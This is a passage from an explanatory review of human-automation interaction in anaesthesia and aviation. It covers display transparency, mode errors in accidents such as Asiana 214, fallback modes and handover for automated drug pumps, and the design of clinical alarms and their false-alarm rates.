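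### How much transparency helps

In one of several reviews of the evidence on transparency, Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and found 17 suitable experiments. Transparency generally seemed to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding to workload, when people responded to the automation's proposals or supervised it. This favourable conclusion does not extend to people who only monitored it. Over half of the experiments used military tasks, and none used medical tasks.

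Two statistical summaries differ on whether transparency improves performance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes the results of Sargent and colleagues, who found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. But when Rajabiyazdi combined ten experiments in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, the results did not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. Although this inconclusive average does not show that transparency is useless, it suggests that the effect depends heavily on what a particular display shows.

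Experiments differ a good deal in what their displays show, even when they follow the same theory. Eight of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe's review used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which has three levels. The first shows the automation's goals, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers had put different information at the same level, sometimes within a single interface. They concluded that it was too early to treat the model as validated.

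Results can also fail to replicate. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, Tatasciore and colleagues compared a display of the aid's priorities with one that also showed how it had made its calculations and the results it predicted for each plan. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) used a similar task but did not reproduce the benefits its researchers had found before. One possible reason is that participants could also choose how much information to see, which may have changed how they worked.

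The best evidence on professional operators comes from nuclear control rooms. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what controllers, safety interlocks and other automatic programs were doing to individual parts of the plant. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own separate displays, and the displays did not improve performance.

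The difference could be due to the type of automation or to where the information was displayed. Van de Merwe and colleagues also noticed that results varied with how well designers had integrated transparency into the operator's main display. Both explanations support showing a pump's target and dose on the patient monitor. A pump's controller does one narrow job, like the automation in the first two nuclear experiments, and the anaesthetist is already looking at the monitor. An AI system that manages several treatments would be more like the procedure automation, so designers have less reason to expect the same benefit.

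An experiment with ship navigators gives some support for showing the reasoning of more complex automation. In Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 navigators supervised an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The system's transparency affected their situation awareness and performance but not their workload, and the thesis favours transparency.

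### Costs in workload and misplaced trust

Most experiments find that extra information doesn't increase workload, which is surprising because it takes time to read. The usual explanation is that a good display saves people from working out what the automation is doing. However, an earlier review noted one study in which people's pupils widened with more transparency, a sign of mental effort. Participants in many of the experiments also had little to do except judge the automation's advice, whereas an anaesthetist has to do this among other tasks. The cluttered driving display also suggests that there is a limit to how much information helps.

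Misplaced trust is the more serious cost, and a study's overall results can conceal it. If an aid is right in a share *r* of cases, then

accuracy = *r* × *H* + (1 − *r*) × *C*

where *H* is how often people accept right advice and *C* is how often they reject wrong advice. Only *C* measures whether people catch failures. Suppose *r* is 0.75, and a new display raises *H* from 0.80 to 0.95 but leaves *C* at 0.50. Accuracy rises from 72.5% to about 84%, although people are missing half of the failures, just as they did before. With a pump that is right in 499 cases out of 500, *C* makes up only 0.2% of the result, so a display could make people worse at catching failures and still improve their accuracy.

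An explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, particularly if they only glance at it. Something like this has happened in experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their group's earlier studies, transparency mainly helped people accept right advice, and made them more inclined to agree with the aid in general. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, it made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps, but that some studies found no benefit and one found a harmful bias towards agreeing. In Sargent and colleagues' summary, people used transparent automation more accurately but also depended on it more.

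Transparency can fail to help operators catch errors when the automation is highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable an aid would be before each block of trials. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when the aid's reliability was low but not when it was high, perhaps because those using the more reliable aid did not study the information closely enough. Similarly, an anaesthetist who has used a pump in 200 uneventful operations has little reason to read its explanation of the next dose.

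## Mode changes, fallback states and handover to the operator

A vasopressor pump's behaviour depends on its mode, the set of rules it is following. In automatic mode, it gives more drug when the patient's blood pressure falls, whereas in manual mode it keeps to the rate the anaesthetist has set, regardless of the pressure. An anaesthetist who wrongly believes the pump is in automatic mode will see the pressure fall and wait for the pump to correct it.

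In a mode error, the operator takes an action that would be correct in a different mode from the one the system is in. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) traces the idea to simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until someone pressed a key, so a mode error always involved a wrong action. A mode error may have contributed to an airliner crash near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilot appears to have entered "33" to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a mode in which "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. At 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is a descent of about 820 feet a minute, so the command was for roughly four times the intended rate.

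Newer automation can work for hours without further instructions, so a mode error can also consist of doing nothing, like the anaesthetist who waits.

### Modes that change without a command

Automation can change modes without anyone selecting the new one. In a 1990 accident at Bangalore, the pilot set a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target altitude. This activated OPEN DESCENT, a mode that kept the engines at idle and controlled speed by raising or lowering the nose. The crew found out ten seconds before impact. There were at least five ways to activate the mode, three of which did not involve selecting it.

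Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots keep track of modes. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated trip with events designed to reveal what they knew about the automation. When they had to abort a take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was in control. Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was just following standard procedure. A few of the others could describe the modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but had not used it in time.

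Later, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to disengage it, and fourteen believed that at least one wrong method would work. About half did not know what the automation would do if it lost the radio signal that guides the descent. The researchers chose these events to expose problems, so the figures don't measure how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights.

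### Asiana flight 214

Twenty years later, an unnoticed mode change contributed to the crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* is the official account, and Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014) goes through the full investigation report step by step.

On 6 July 2013, the aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot flying had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. To descend faster, the pilot then chose "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the automation raised the nose and added thrust.

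The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The pilot believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the selected speed of 137 knots.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots and slowing quickly because the engines were still at idle. A low-speed warning came at 120 knots. The instructor in the other seat pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, too late for the aircraft to climb away. It hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

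The cockpit display showed the word HOLD, but none of the three pilots noticed it. The label was also easy to misread, since "hold" could just as well mean holding the speed. According to Informa Markets, more experienced 777 pilots knew this behaviour as the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change. AOPA, a US pilots' association, reported that the pilot flying told investigators of being "astonished" that the system had let the speed drop so far.

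The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB investigation, explains that the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode if both pilots' flight directors (displays that guide manual flying) had been off at the same time. The pilot flying switched one off, but the other stayed on. Boeing's manuals did not mention the practice of switching both off and on again to reset the autothrottle.

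Besides mode confusion, the NTSB blamed the badly managed descent, poor monitoring of the speed and the crew's delay in abandoning the landing after they saw that they were low and slow. Fatigue contributed, as did the pilot's failure to call out mode changes, which denied the other two a chance to object. But the crew's most important instrument looked right when they had to decide whether to continue. A pump that has left automatic mode can likewise show a normal pressure for several minutes.

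### A controller that was off but still delivering

Woods and colleagues describe an automatic infusion controller that was new to heart surgery at the time. It counted drops falling through a small chamber, compared the count with a target and adjusted the flow. It had three buttons and a small panel for the target rate and messages. If it could not regulate the flow, it stopped automatic control and sounded an alarm.

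During a coronary bypass operation, the patient's systolic pressure rose above 160, and a physician started a controller to deliver nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, at 10 drops a minute. Someone had assembled the controller so that the drug could flow freely through it, but a closed valve further down the tube was holding the drug back.

| What the physicians did | What the device indicated | What the drug was doing |
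|---|---|---|
| Started the controller | No flow | Blocked by the closed valve |
| Opened the valve and restarted | No flow | Pouring into the patient |
| Pressed "off" | Nothing | Still pouring into the patient |

The second alarm was wrong because the drug was now running in a continuous stream, so the sensor counted no separate drops. Switching the device off cut the power but left the tube open.

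The systolic pressure fell below 60. The physicians looked for the cause and ruled out the controller because they saw that it was off. They treated the low pressure successfully with other drugs, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. Later, they found the 250 ml bag of nitroprusside empty. The bag would have taken more than eight hours to empty at the ordered rate if the tubing formed 20 drops per millilitre, a common size.

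The panel did not show the actual flow, the amount delivered or whether the path to the patient was open. The physicians could hardly get this information elsewhere, because the drop sensor covered the chamber, a foil shield hid the bag and the tubes of five controllers ran side by side. The message also gave a conclusion instead of an observation. "No drops detected" would have been true both times and might have prompted someone to ask why.

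Even when the controller did stop, physicians had trouble working out what had happened. The same problem could produce different messages depending on the device's mode, which the panel did not show. After a series of alarms, the physicians could not tell whether the patient had received any drug between one alarm and the next. Alarms were most frequent as the patient came off the heart-lung machine, when the physicians were busiest and most needed the controllers.

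Machines can still stop without alerting the operator. In an incident report from ANZCP (2024), the college for heart-lung machine specialists in Australia and New Zealand, the main pump stopped during a bypass operation with no alarm or message. The specialist had been taking a blood sample and changing other settings, then noticed that the pump was not turning and the reservoir was full. The patient was unharmed.

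### Choosing a fallback mode

When a device detects a fault and leaves automatic control, it enters a fallback mode. The simplest fallback is to stop the drug, but this is dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure depends on it.

A device can be designed to err in one direction if that is much safer than erring in the other. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) tests a system that gives an anaesthetic, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. The system judges the depth of anaesthesia from the bispectral index, a score based on the brain's electrical activity. If the signal becomes unreliable, the system gradually raises the target level of propofol, the anaesthetic, because waking during surgery is worse than a somewhat deep anaesthetic. The screen needs to give this reason, or the rising dose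 would look like a response to the patient.

A vasopressor has no such safe direction, so continuing at a fixed rate is a reasonable fallback for a short time. The pump should return to the rate from just before the signal went bad. In the earlier example of a slow bleed, the pump was giving 5.75 units a minute after 15 minutes. If the pressure sensor disconnects then and its reading drops to zero, the controller may raise the dose to its maximum of 10 units a minute before it detects the fault. Fixing the dose there would raise the pressure by 4.25 × 4 = 17 mmHg.

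A pump at its maximum needs a different fallback. Its sensor still works and the patient still needs the drug, so it should keep delivering the maximum and alert the anaesthetist. It should also stop accumulating error, to prevent windup. Switching off would remove all support at once, much as disconnecting the autopilot did for the China Airlines 747.

### Handing over

A good handover gives the operator five pieces of information in order. Here they are for the bleeding patient whose sensor has just disconnected:

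1. **The change.** "Automatic control has stopped." This comes with an alarm and stays on the screen until the anaesthetist responds, because a small label that changes is easy to miss.
2. **The reason.** "No signal from the arterial line since 10:42." The message gives what the device detected and doesn't guess at the cause.
3. **What the device is doing now.** "Delivering 5.75 units a minute. Not responding to blood pressure." The rate comes from the pump's own measurement of what it delivers.
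4. **Recent treatment and trends.** A graph shows that the pressure held steady at 75 mmHg while the dose nearly tripled in 15 minutes.
5. **What the operator must do.** "Measure the pressure with the arm cuff now. Reconnect the line or set the rate by hand."

The fourth item changes how urgent the problem is. If the patient's needs had been steady, the fixed rate might have been adequate for some time. This patient's pressure will start to fall by 1 mmHg a minute and reach 60 in a quarter of an hour, and the usual low-pressure alarm won't sound because its sensor is disconnected. The graph also gives the anaesthetist a start on finding the cause, which a later section covers. (This order is an argument from the cases above, and an experiment would have to show whether it works better than another.)

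The operator may also start the handover. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, recommend that clinicians follow a rule from aviation. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or disengage it, until they do. The advice is sensible, but whether it works depends on the design. Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study were wrong about how to disengage a mode, and pressing "off" on the infusion controller did not improve safety. A device needs one obvious way to leave automatic control, and the screen should show what the drug will do next before the operator takes control.

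### Returning to automatic control

While the anaesthetist is in charge, the controller's stored information goes out of date. Suppose the anaesthetist raises the rate to 8 units a minute, reconnects the sensor and sees a steady 75 mmHg. If the controller resumes at its old rate of 5.75, the pressure will drop by 2.25 × 4 = 9 mmHg before the controller corrects it.

Engineers avoid this with what they call bumpless transfer, which makes the first automatic rate equal to the last manual one. In the PID formula from the first section, the accumulated error carries the controller's memory, so the device resets it to

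∫*e* d*t* = (manual rate ÷ *K*p − *e* − *K*d d*e*/d*t*) ÷ *K*i

If the pressure is steady and on target, the two error terms are zero, and the controller starts at exactly 8 units.

This doesn't account for drugs given by syringe. If the anaesthetist injected phenylephrine a minute earlier, the blood pressure may be high for a while, and the controller will cut the infusion. When the injection wears off, the pressure will fall. The controller will then raise the infusion, but the increase will take several minutes to work. The device therefore needs data on manual doses, entered by the anaesthetist or taken from the electronic anaesthesia record.

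Nagata and colleagues' system depends on such a record even more. It calculates how much propofol is in the patient and compares this with the bispectral index to estimate how sensitive the patient is to the drug. An unrecorded injection would make the patient seem more sensitive than they are, and the system would later give too little. In the trial, the device delivered the opening doses, so its calculation included them. Before automatic control resumes after a period of manual control, the screen should list the doses on record, the target and the first planned rate, so that the anaesthetist can correct them.

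### Mode switches in automated anaesthesia

Automated anaesthesia also involves planned mode changes. In Nagata and colleagues' trial, automatic control began only after the patient was unconscious and the muscle relaxant had taken effect. It then kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation all in range for 87% of the operation, compared with 65% under manual control.

According to Ito, Mitarai and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, anaesthetists still have to switch modes by hand around the start and end of anaesthesia, and researchers have largely overlooked this task. Each switch can lead to a mode error. An anaesthetist who is busy positioning the patient may forget to switch modes and assume that the system is already adjusting the drugs.

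The system cannot time the switch from vital signs alone, because it has to raise the painkiller before the first incision. Ito and colleagues looked for a visible cue in security-camera videos of 110 operations. The best cue was surgeons starting to cover the patient with sterile drapes, a median of 7.7 minutes before the incision. Their software, which looks for the blue of the drapes, detected the start of draping in 95 of 96 videos. The median error was 19 seconds, but the standard deviation was 166 seconds, so some detections were minutes off. They also excluded 11 videos in which the drapes were transparent or something blocked the view.

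The team has not connected the software to an anaesthesia machine. If someone does, the machine will change modes without a command, as the aircraft at Bangalore did. Sarter and Woods suggest "management by consent", in which every person and machine involved must agree to an input before it takes effect. In the operating theatre, the machine could announce that draping has begun and ask the anaesthetist to confirm the switch. This keeps one manual step, but the anaesthetist no longer has to remember it. Sarter and Woods also warn that asking for agreement to everything would defeat the purpose of sharing the work, so the designer should require consent only for changes that matter.

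### Labels and expected behaviour

Most devices show their mode as a word or abbreviation. Woods and colleagues object that a label shows only the current state, while the operator needs to notice the change. With a label, the operator also has to remember what each mode does. On one airliner's display, a descent of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same apart from the label.

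The alternative is to draw what the automation has done and what it will do under its present rules. On a pump, the modes could look like this:

| Mode | Label | Drawing of expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | AUTO | A target line runs ahead of the pressure trace, and the dose line bends to follow the patient's needs |
| Manual | MANUAL | The pressure trace continues without a target line, and the dose line runs flat |
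| Fixed rate after sensor loss | FIXED | The pressure trace ends in a gap, and the dose line runs flat |
| Stopped | STOP | The dose line drops to zero, and the drug's effect fades over the next few minutes |

An anaesthetist who sees a flat dose line beside a falling pressure can tell that the pump will not respond, without knowing what FIXED means. Sarter and Woods proposed displays of this kind, which trace past and predicted behaviour, but did not test them. They noted that the prediction is difficult because it has to allow for future events that could change the mode. They found little research to guide designers on showing modes, as did Woods and colleagues.

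The closest experimental evidence is the transparency studies in the previous section, which had mixed results. The Asiana crew had a graphical display of how far they were above the correct descent path, but they responded to it slowly. A graphical display of the mode, like the leaning line on the tank display, helps only once the operator looks at it, so an unexpected mode change also needs an alert.

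## Alarms and warnings about the automation

Some failures that call for an alarm are easy for a device to detect. When a cable comes loose, for example, the signal vanishes. Most are harder to detect, because the measurement that would reveal them also varies when nothing is wrong.

### A threshold on noisy evidence

Suppose a pump compares its arterial catheter with an arm cuff every five minutes, and sounds an alarm if the catheter reads higher by more than a set amount. While both work, the difference averages zero and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. Then the catheter's sensor starts to drift upwards by 1 mmHg a minute. (These numbers are invented.)

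| Alarm threshold | Time for the drift to reach it | Normal checks that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mmHg | 4 minutes | 16% | Half an hour |
| 8 mmHg | 8 minutes | 2.3% | 3.7 hours |
| 12 mmHg | 12 minutes | 0.13% | 2.6 days |

A high alarm threshold on a drug pump almost eliminates false alarms, but when the pump gives too little drug, the alarm sounds later than it would with a low threshold.

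Each time an alarm system checks for a fault, there are four possible outcomes. If there is a fault, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If there is no fault, it either sounds (a false alarm) or correctly stays silent. Moving the alarm's threshold reduces misses or false alarms only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the designer needs better evidence, such as readings from a more precise blood-pressure cuff.

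### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm catches 95% of faults and sounds on 5% of normal checks, which seems respectable. In 100,000 checks, this happens:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 95 | 5 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *h* the share of faults the alarm catches and *f* the share of normal checks on which it sounds, then

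P(fault, given an alarm) = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because faults are so rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate, *f*, than on the detection rate, *h*. Catching every fault would leave that share at about 2%, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% of normal checks would raise it to about 49%.

Raising the threshold alone can't achieve this improvement. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width with and without a fault, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms to 0.1% would also cut the share of faults detected from 95% to about 58%. Averaging two measurements would keep detection at 94% with the same false alarm rate, if their errors are independent. If the patient's shivering disturbs both measurements, the second adds little.

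### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested distinguishing two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it does not. In Meyer's experiment, students judged the output of a simulated production line with the help of a warning light. They partly adjusted to how good the warning was, but they kept responding to a worthless one throughout the experiment, especially when it was built into the display they were reading.

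In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong but has never missed a fault, a rational operator will double-check it when it sounds and ignore the machine when the alarm is silent.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all of these failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

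Misses had the predicted effect. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms harmed performance more than the theory predicts. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, longer than students without an alarm took to spot the failure (0.91 seconds). They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge, although silence always meant that there was no failure.

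In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched for system failures. When the pilots had little else to do, they caught every failure. The table shows the results for failures that occurred while they were inspecting a target.

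| Alarm | Failures caught | Time from alarm to first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 seconds (from the failure) |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 4 seconds |

Busy pilots did much better with no alarm than with either unreliable alarm. In quiet periods, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms spent 11% of their time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm, so the alarm saved them little attention. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the percentages are rough.

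False alarms can make people stop relying on a system's all-clear signals, even when most of its alarms are right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students search blurred images for a particular digit, with a red or green cue before each image. When 75% of red cues were right, students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were right. When 95% of red cues were right, students used the green cues. The accuracy of the green cues had no effect on how students responded to red ones. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same one-way effect in response times, but not in how confident people felt.

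These results suggest that designers should worry more about false alarms than about misses, but the experiments made misses unusually obvious. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen red after each wrong answer, and Wickens and colleagues sounded a loud alarm when a pilot had overlooked a failure for 30 seconds. An anaesthetist whose pump alarm misses a drifting sensor may never find out, and would then have no reason to rely on the alarm less. The laboratory alarms were also very poor, and faults were common. In the rare-fault example, even the improved alarm is right only about half the time.

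### Alarm overload in hospitals

Nurses also have to notice a pump's alarm among all the others. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (August 2026) reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. More than 80% require no action. Many of these correctly report that the heart rate crossed the limit, but the limit was wrong for that patient. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) identifies unsuitable limits as the main cause.

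Hospital staff respond to alarms much as the experiments predict. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) reports that nurses in a children's unit ignored the monitors, changed the limits or switched the alarms off. In an intensive care unit observed for *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* (2024), staff paused or ignored most alarms that were not red. They also said that they used the pattern of alarms to track a patient's condition, so even an alarm that needs no response can provide some information.

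Hospitals can remove many alarms cheaply:

- A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cites a study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, without apparent harm to patients.
- For newborns, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that a blood-oxygen limit of 88% and a delay of 15 seconds can together cut alarms by over 85%. The delay filters out brief dips and movement.
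- In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* (2026), filters for faulty readings and clinical relevance reduced alerts for oxygen below 92% from a median of 16 per patient per day to none.

A designer who reduces the number of alarms also needs to know how many real emergencies still set off an alarm, and how much later, because switching off every alarm would reduce the number too. A delay of 15 seconds matters little when a failure takes ten minutes to cause harm.

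Hospitals can also try to speed up nurses' responses to alarms. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), intensive care nurses who received a simple reminder responded about 15–23% faster. This helps when an alarm is important, but nurses also hurry to many unimportant ones.

### Alarms that state how likely a fault is

A likelihood alarm has two or more thresholds. Weak evidence of a fault produces a warning, such as an amber light, and strong evidence produces a full alarm. Unlike the continuous confidence displays described earlier, a likelihood alarm alerts the operator only when the evidence crosses a threshold. The idea dates from the 1980s. An early experiment with only four participants found that it could improve performance on both the monitoring task and the operator's other work.

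Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarm systems with two, three and four stages, counting silence as a stage. People made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with two.

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers shows how people use the extra information. Sixty participants placed orders for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected each container of product. The system had two versions, which both reacted to the same 68 containers in every 100. One version gave a red alarm for all 68. The other gave a red alarm for 16, of which 14 were actually faulty, and an amber warning for the other 52. Half of the participants could look at the raw data before deciding.

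| | Single alarm | Likelihood system, red | Likelihood system, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on it, when they could not check | About two thirds | 99% | 31% |
| Checked it first, when they could | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the likelihood system got more of their ordering done in both conditions. They also made fewer wrong decisions about the containers when they couldn't check, but both groups made equally few when they could.

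However, people who couldn't check ignored most of the amber warnings, including those for faulty containers. This problem gets worse when faults are rare. In the earlier example, suppose the designer keeps the existing threshold, which 5% of normal checks trigger, for the amber warning and adds a stricter one, which 0.1% trigger, for the red alarm. About 37% of red alarms would then be real, but under 1% of amber warnings would be, and the amber warnings would include 37 of the 95 faults the system catches. An anaesthetist will soon stop reacting to amber, so it should probably be a silent mark on the screen or prompt the device to run a check, such as an extra cuff reading.

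Alarms can also vary with the importance of the problem. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010), written for US nuclear safety reviews, recommends grading the automation's messages by importance so that they do not intrude too much. Importance is separate from likelihood. A possible failure of the pump's drug supply may deserve a loud alarm even if it is unlikely, because the patient depends on the drug.

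### Warnings before a limit is reached

A warning can also come before anything has crossed a danger limit. One example is the countdown to a pump's maximum rate, described in the section on masking. Another is software that predicts low blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave in an arterial line. Eichhorn (2024), in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology*, reports that several studies have demonstrated such predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead. Because a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to work, a five-minute warning leaves at most two minutes to look for the cause, while a fifteen-minute warning leaves at least ten.

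A longer forecast usually rests on weaker evidence, so it produces more false alarms. Successful warnings can also look false. If the anaesthetist acts on a prediction, or an automatic pump raises the dose in time, and the pressure never falls, nobody can tell whether it would have fallen otherwise. With the pump, the anaesthetist sees a warning of low pressure next to a normal reading and may conclude that the software is unreliable, when the pump is masking the effect of a bleed. For a patient on such a pump, a forecast of the dose would be more useful than a forecast of the pressure.

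### One alarm for one cause

A single problem can set off many alarms. When a patient stops breathing properly, the breathing rate, the blood oxygen and then the heart may each trigger one, and most alarms repeat after about a minute. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, point out that these alarms usually all make the same sound, so a clinician can't tell whether the second alarm is a new problem or a repeat of the first. Their test scenario has three problems but produces 12 alarms in four minutes.

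Automation can add to the number of alarms that a single fault sets off. If an arterial line comes loose, the patient monitor may sound an alarm for the lost pressure signal, and the vasopressor pump may sound one for its missing input and another for leaving automatic control. A shared system could replace the three with one alarm that reads "Arterial line signal lost. Automatic control stopped" and list the separate alarms underneath.

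The evidence that combined alarms help patients is limited. Eichhorn describes AlertWatch OR, which shows the signals from an operation on one screen and can suggest a cause for an abnormality and a test to confirm it. An extensive evaluation found that it improved the process of care but not patients' outcomes after surgery. Grouping alarms can also hide problems. For example, clinicians could miss a bleed if the blood pressure line comes loose at the same time and the system attributes every pressure alarm to the line. A grouped alarm should therefore include only the alarms that the shared cause fully explains, and a new sign of trouble, such as a racing heart, should trigger a separate alarm.

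### Sounds that resemble what they signify

An alarm's sound can let a clinician identify the kind of problem before looking at a screen. IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on medical devices. Its 2006 and 2012 versions specified eight short melodies, one for each kind of problem, all with the same rhythm and in the same octave. People found them very hard to learn. In 2020, the standard replaced them with auditory icons, everyday sounds that suggest the problem. The icon for a ventilation problem is a person breathing in and out, and the one for a power failure is a power saw that fails to start.

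Icons are much easier to recognise:

| Test | Icons | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia staff in a simulated intensive care unit, correct answers | 88% | 43% |
| The same staff, response time | 12 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Alarms heard singly, average score out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Alarms heard in pairs, average score out of 1 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Volunteers in the three-problem scenario, correct out of 12 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
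| The same volunteers, response time | 2.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The first two rows come from *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018), which tested 20 anaesthesia providers. *Experimental Evidence Shows That Auditory Icon Clinical Alerts Work Better Than Tones* (Edworthy, 2025) gives the scores for single and paired alarms. The last two rows come from an experiment by Edworthy and colleagues with 83 volunteers, mostly young women, who also had to watch a stream of letters for repeats. Edworthy led the research behind the new sounds and sits on the committee revising the standard, so independent tests would be valuable. But the new sounds have a large advantage, especially when two alarms sound at once.

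Speech can work even better than icons. Edworthy and colleagues explain that the standards committees rejected spoken alarms because a global standard would have to choose a language, and because patients and visitors would understand every alarm.

An auditory icon identifies the kind of problem but not its direction or severity. The standard adds a "pointer" for severity, a burst of five fast pulses for high priority or three slower ones for medium. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* (Shin, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested pointers that also rise or fall to show whether blood pressure is too high or too low. The 26 clinicians and 19 students identified 90% of these alarms correctly, compared with 80% for an earlier design, and were no slower. They recognised falling pressure less often than rising pressure (81% against 89%), which matters for a vasopressor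 pump because blood pressure tends to fall when the pump stops delivering the drug.

Alarm sounds need to be easy to tell apart as well as pleasant. After one hospital introduced redesigned Philips alarms, anaesthesia staff liked them better but found low and medium priority harder to tell apart, according to *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System* (2026). Manufacturers have also been slow to adopt the icons. They do not have to follow the standard, and clinicians expect alarms to beep.

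The most useful distinction an alarm can make for someone supervising automation is between a problem with the patient and a problem with the device. If the alarm sounds like a failing motor rather than a heartbeat, an anaesthetist knows to check the equipment first. But this works only if the device has correctly identified where the problem is.

### Faults that an alarm cannot detect

An alarm can't report a fault that its sensors don't register or that its software doesn't classify as a problem, wherever its threshold is set. For example, the infusion controller in the heart operation could not recognise a continuous stream of drug.

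An alarm's published hit rate usually covers only the faults its designers thought of. In the rare-fault example, the original alarm misses 5 faults in 94,910 silent checks, so the chance of a fault when it is silent is about 1 in 19,000. If one fault in five leaves no trace in anything the alarm monitors, and the alarm still catches 95% of the others, that chance rises to about 1 in 4,000, nearly five times as high, but the anaesthetist hears no difference.

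Adding a sensor lets an alarm detect more failures, but not all of them. A pump that compares blood pressure readings from a catheter and an arm cuff can detect when the catheter drifts. But if the drug is leaking from a loose connection, both readings fall together and the comparison alarm stays silent. Someone has to find the leak by noticing the wet sheet under the patient's arm.

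## Helping the operator find the cause

A single abnormal reading can show that something is wrong, but to find out what, the operator needs evidence that would differ depending on the cause.

### Four causes of one falling number

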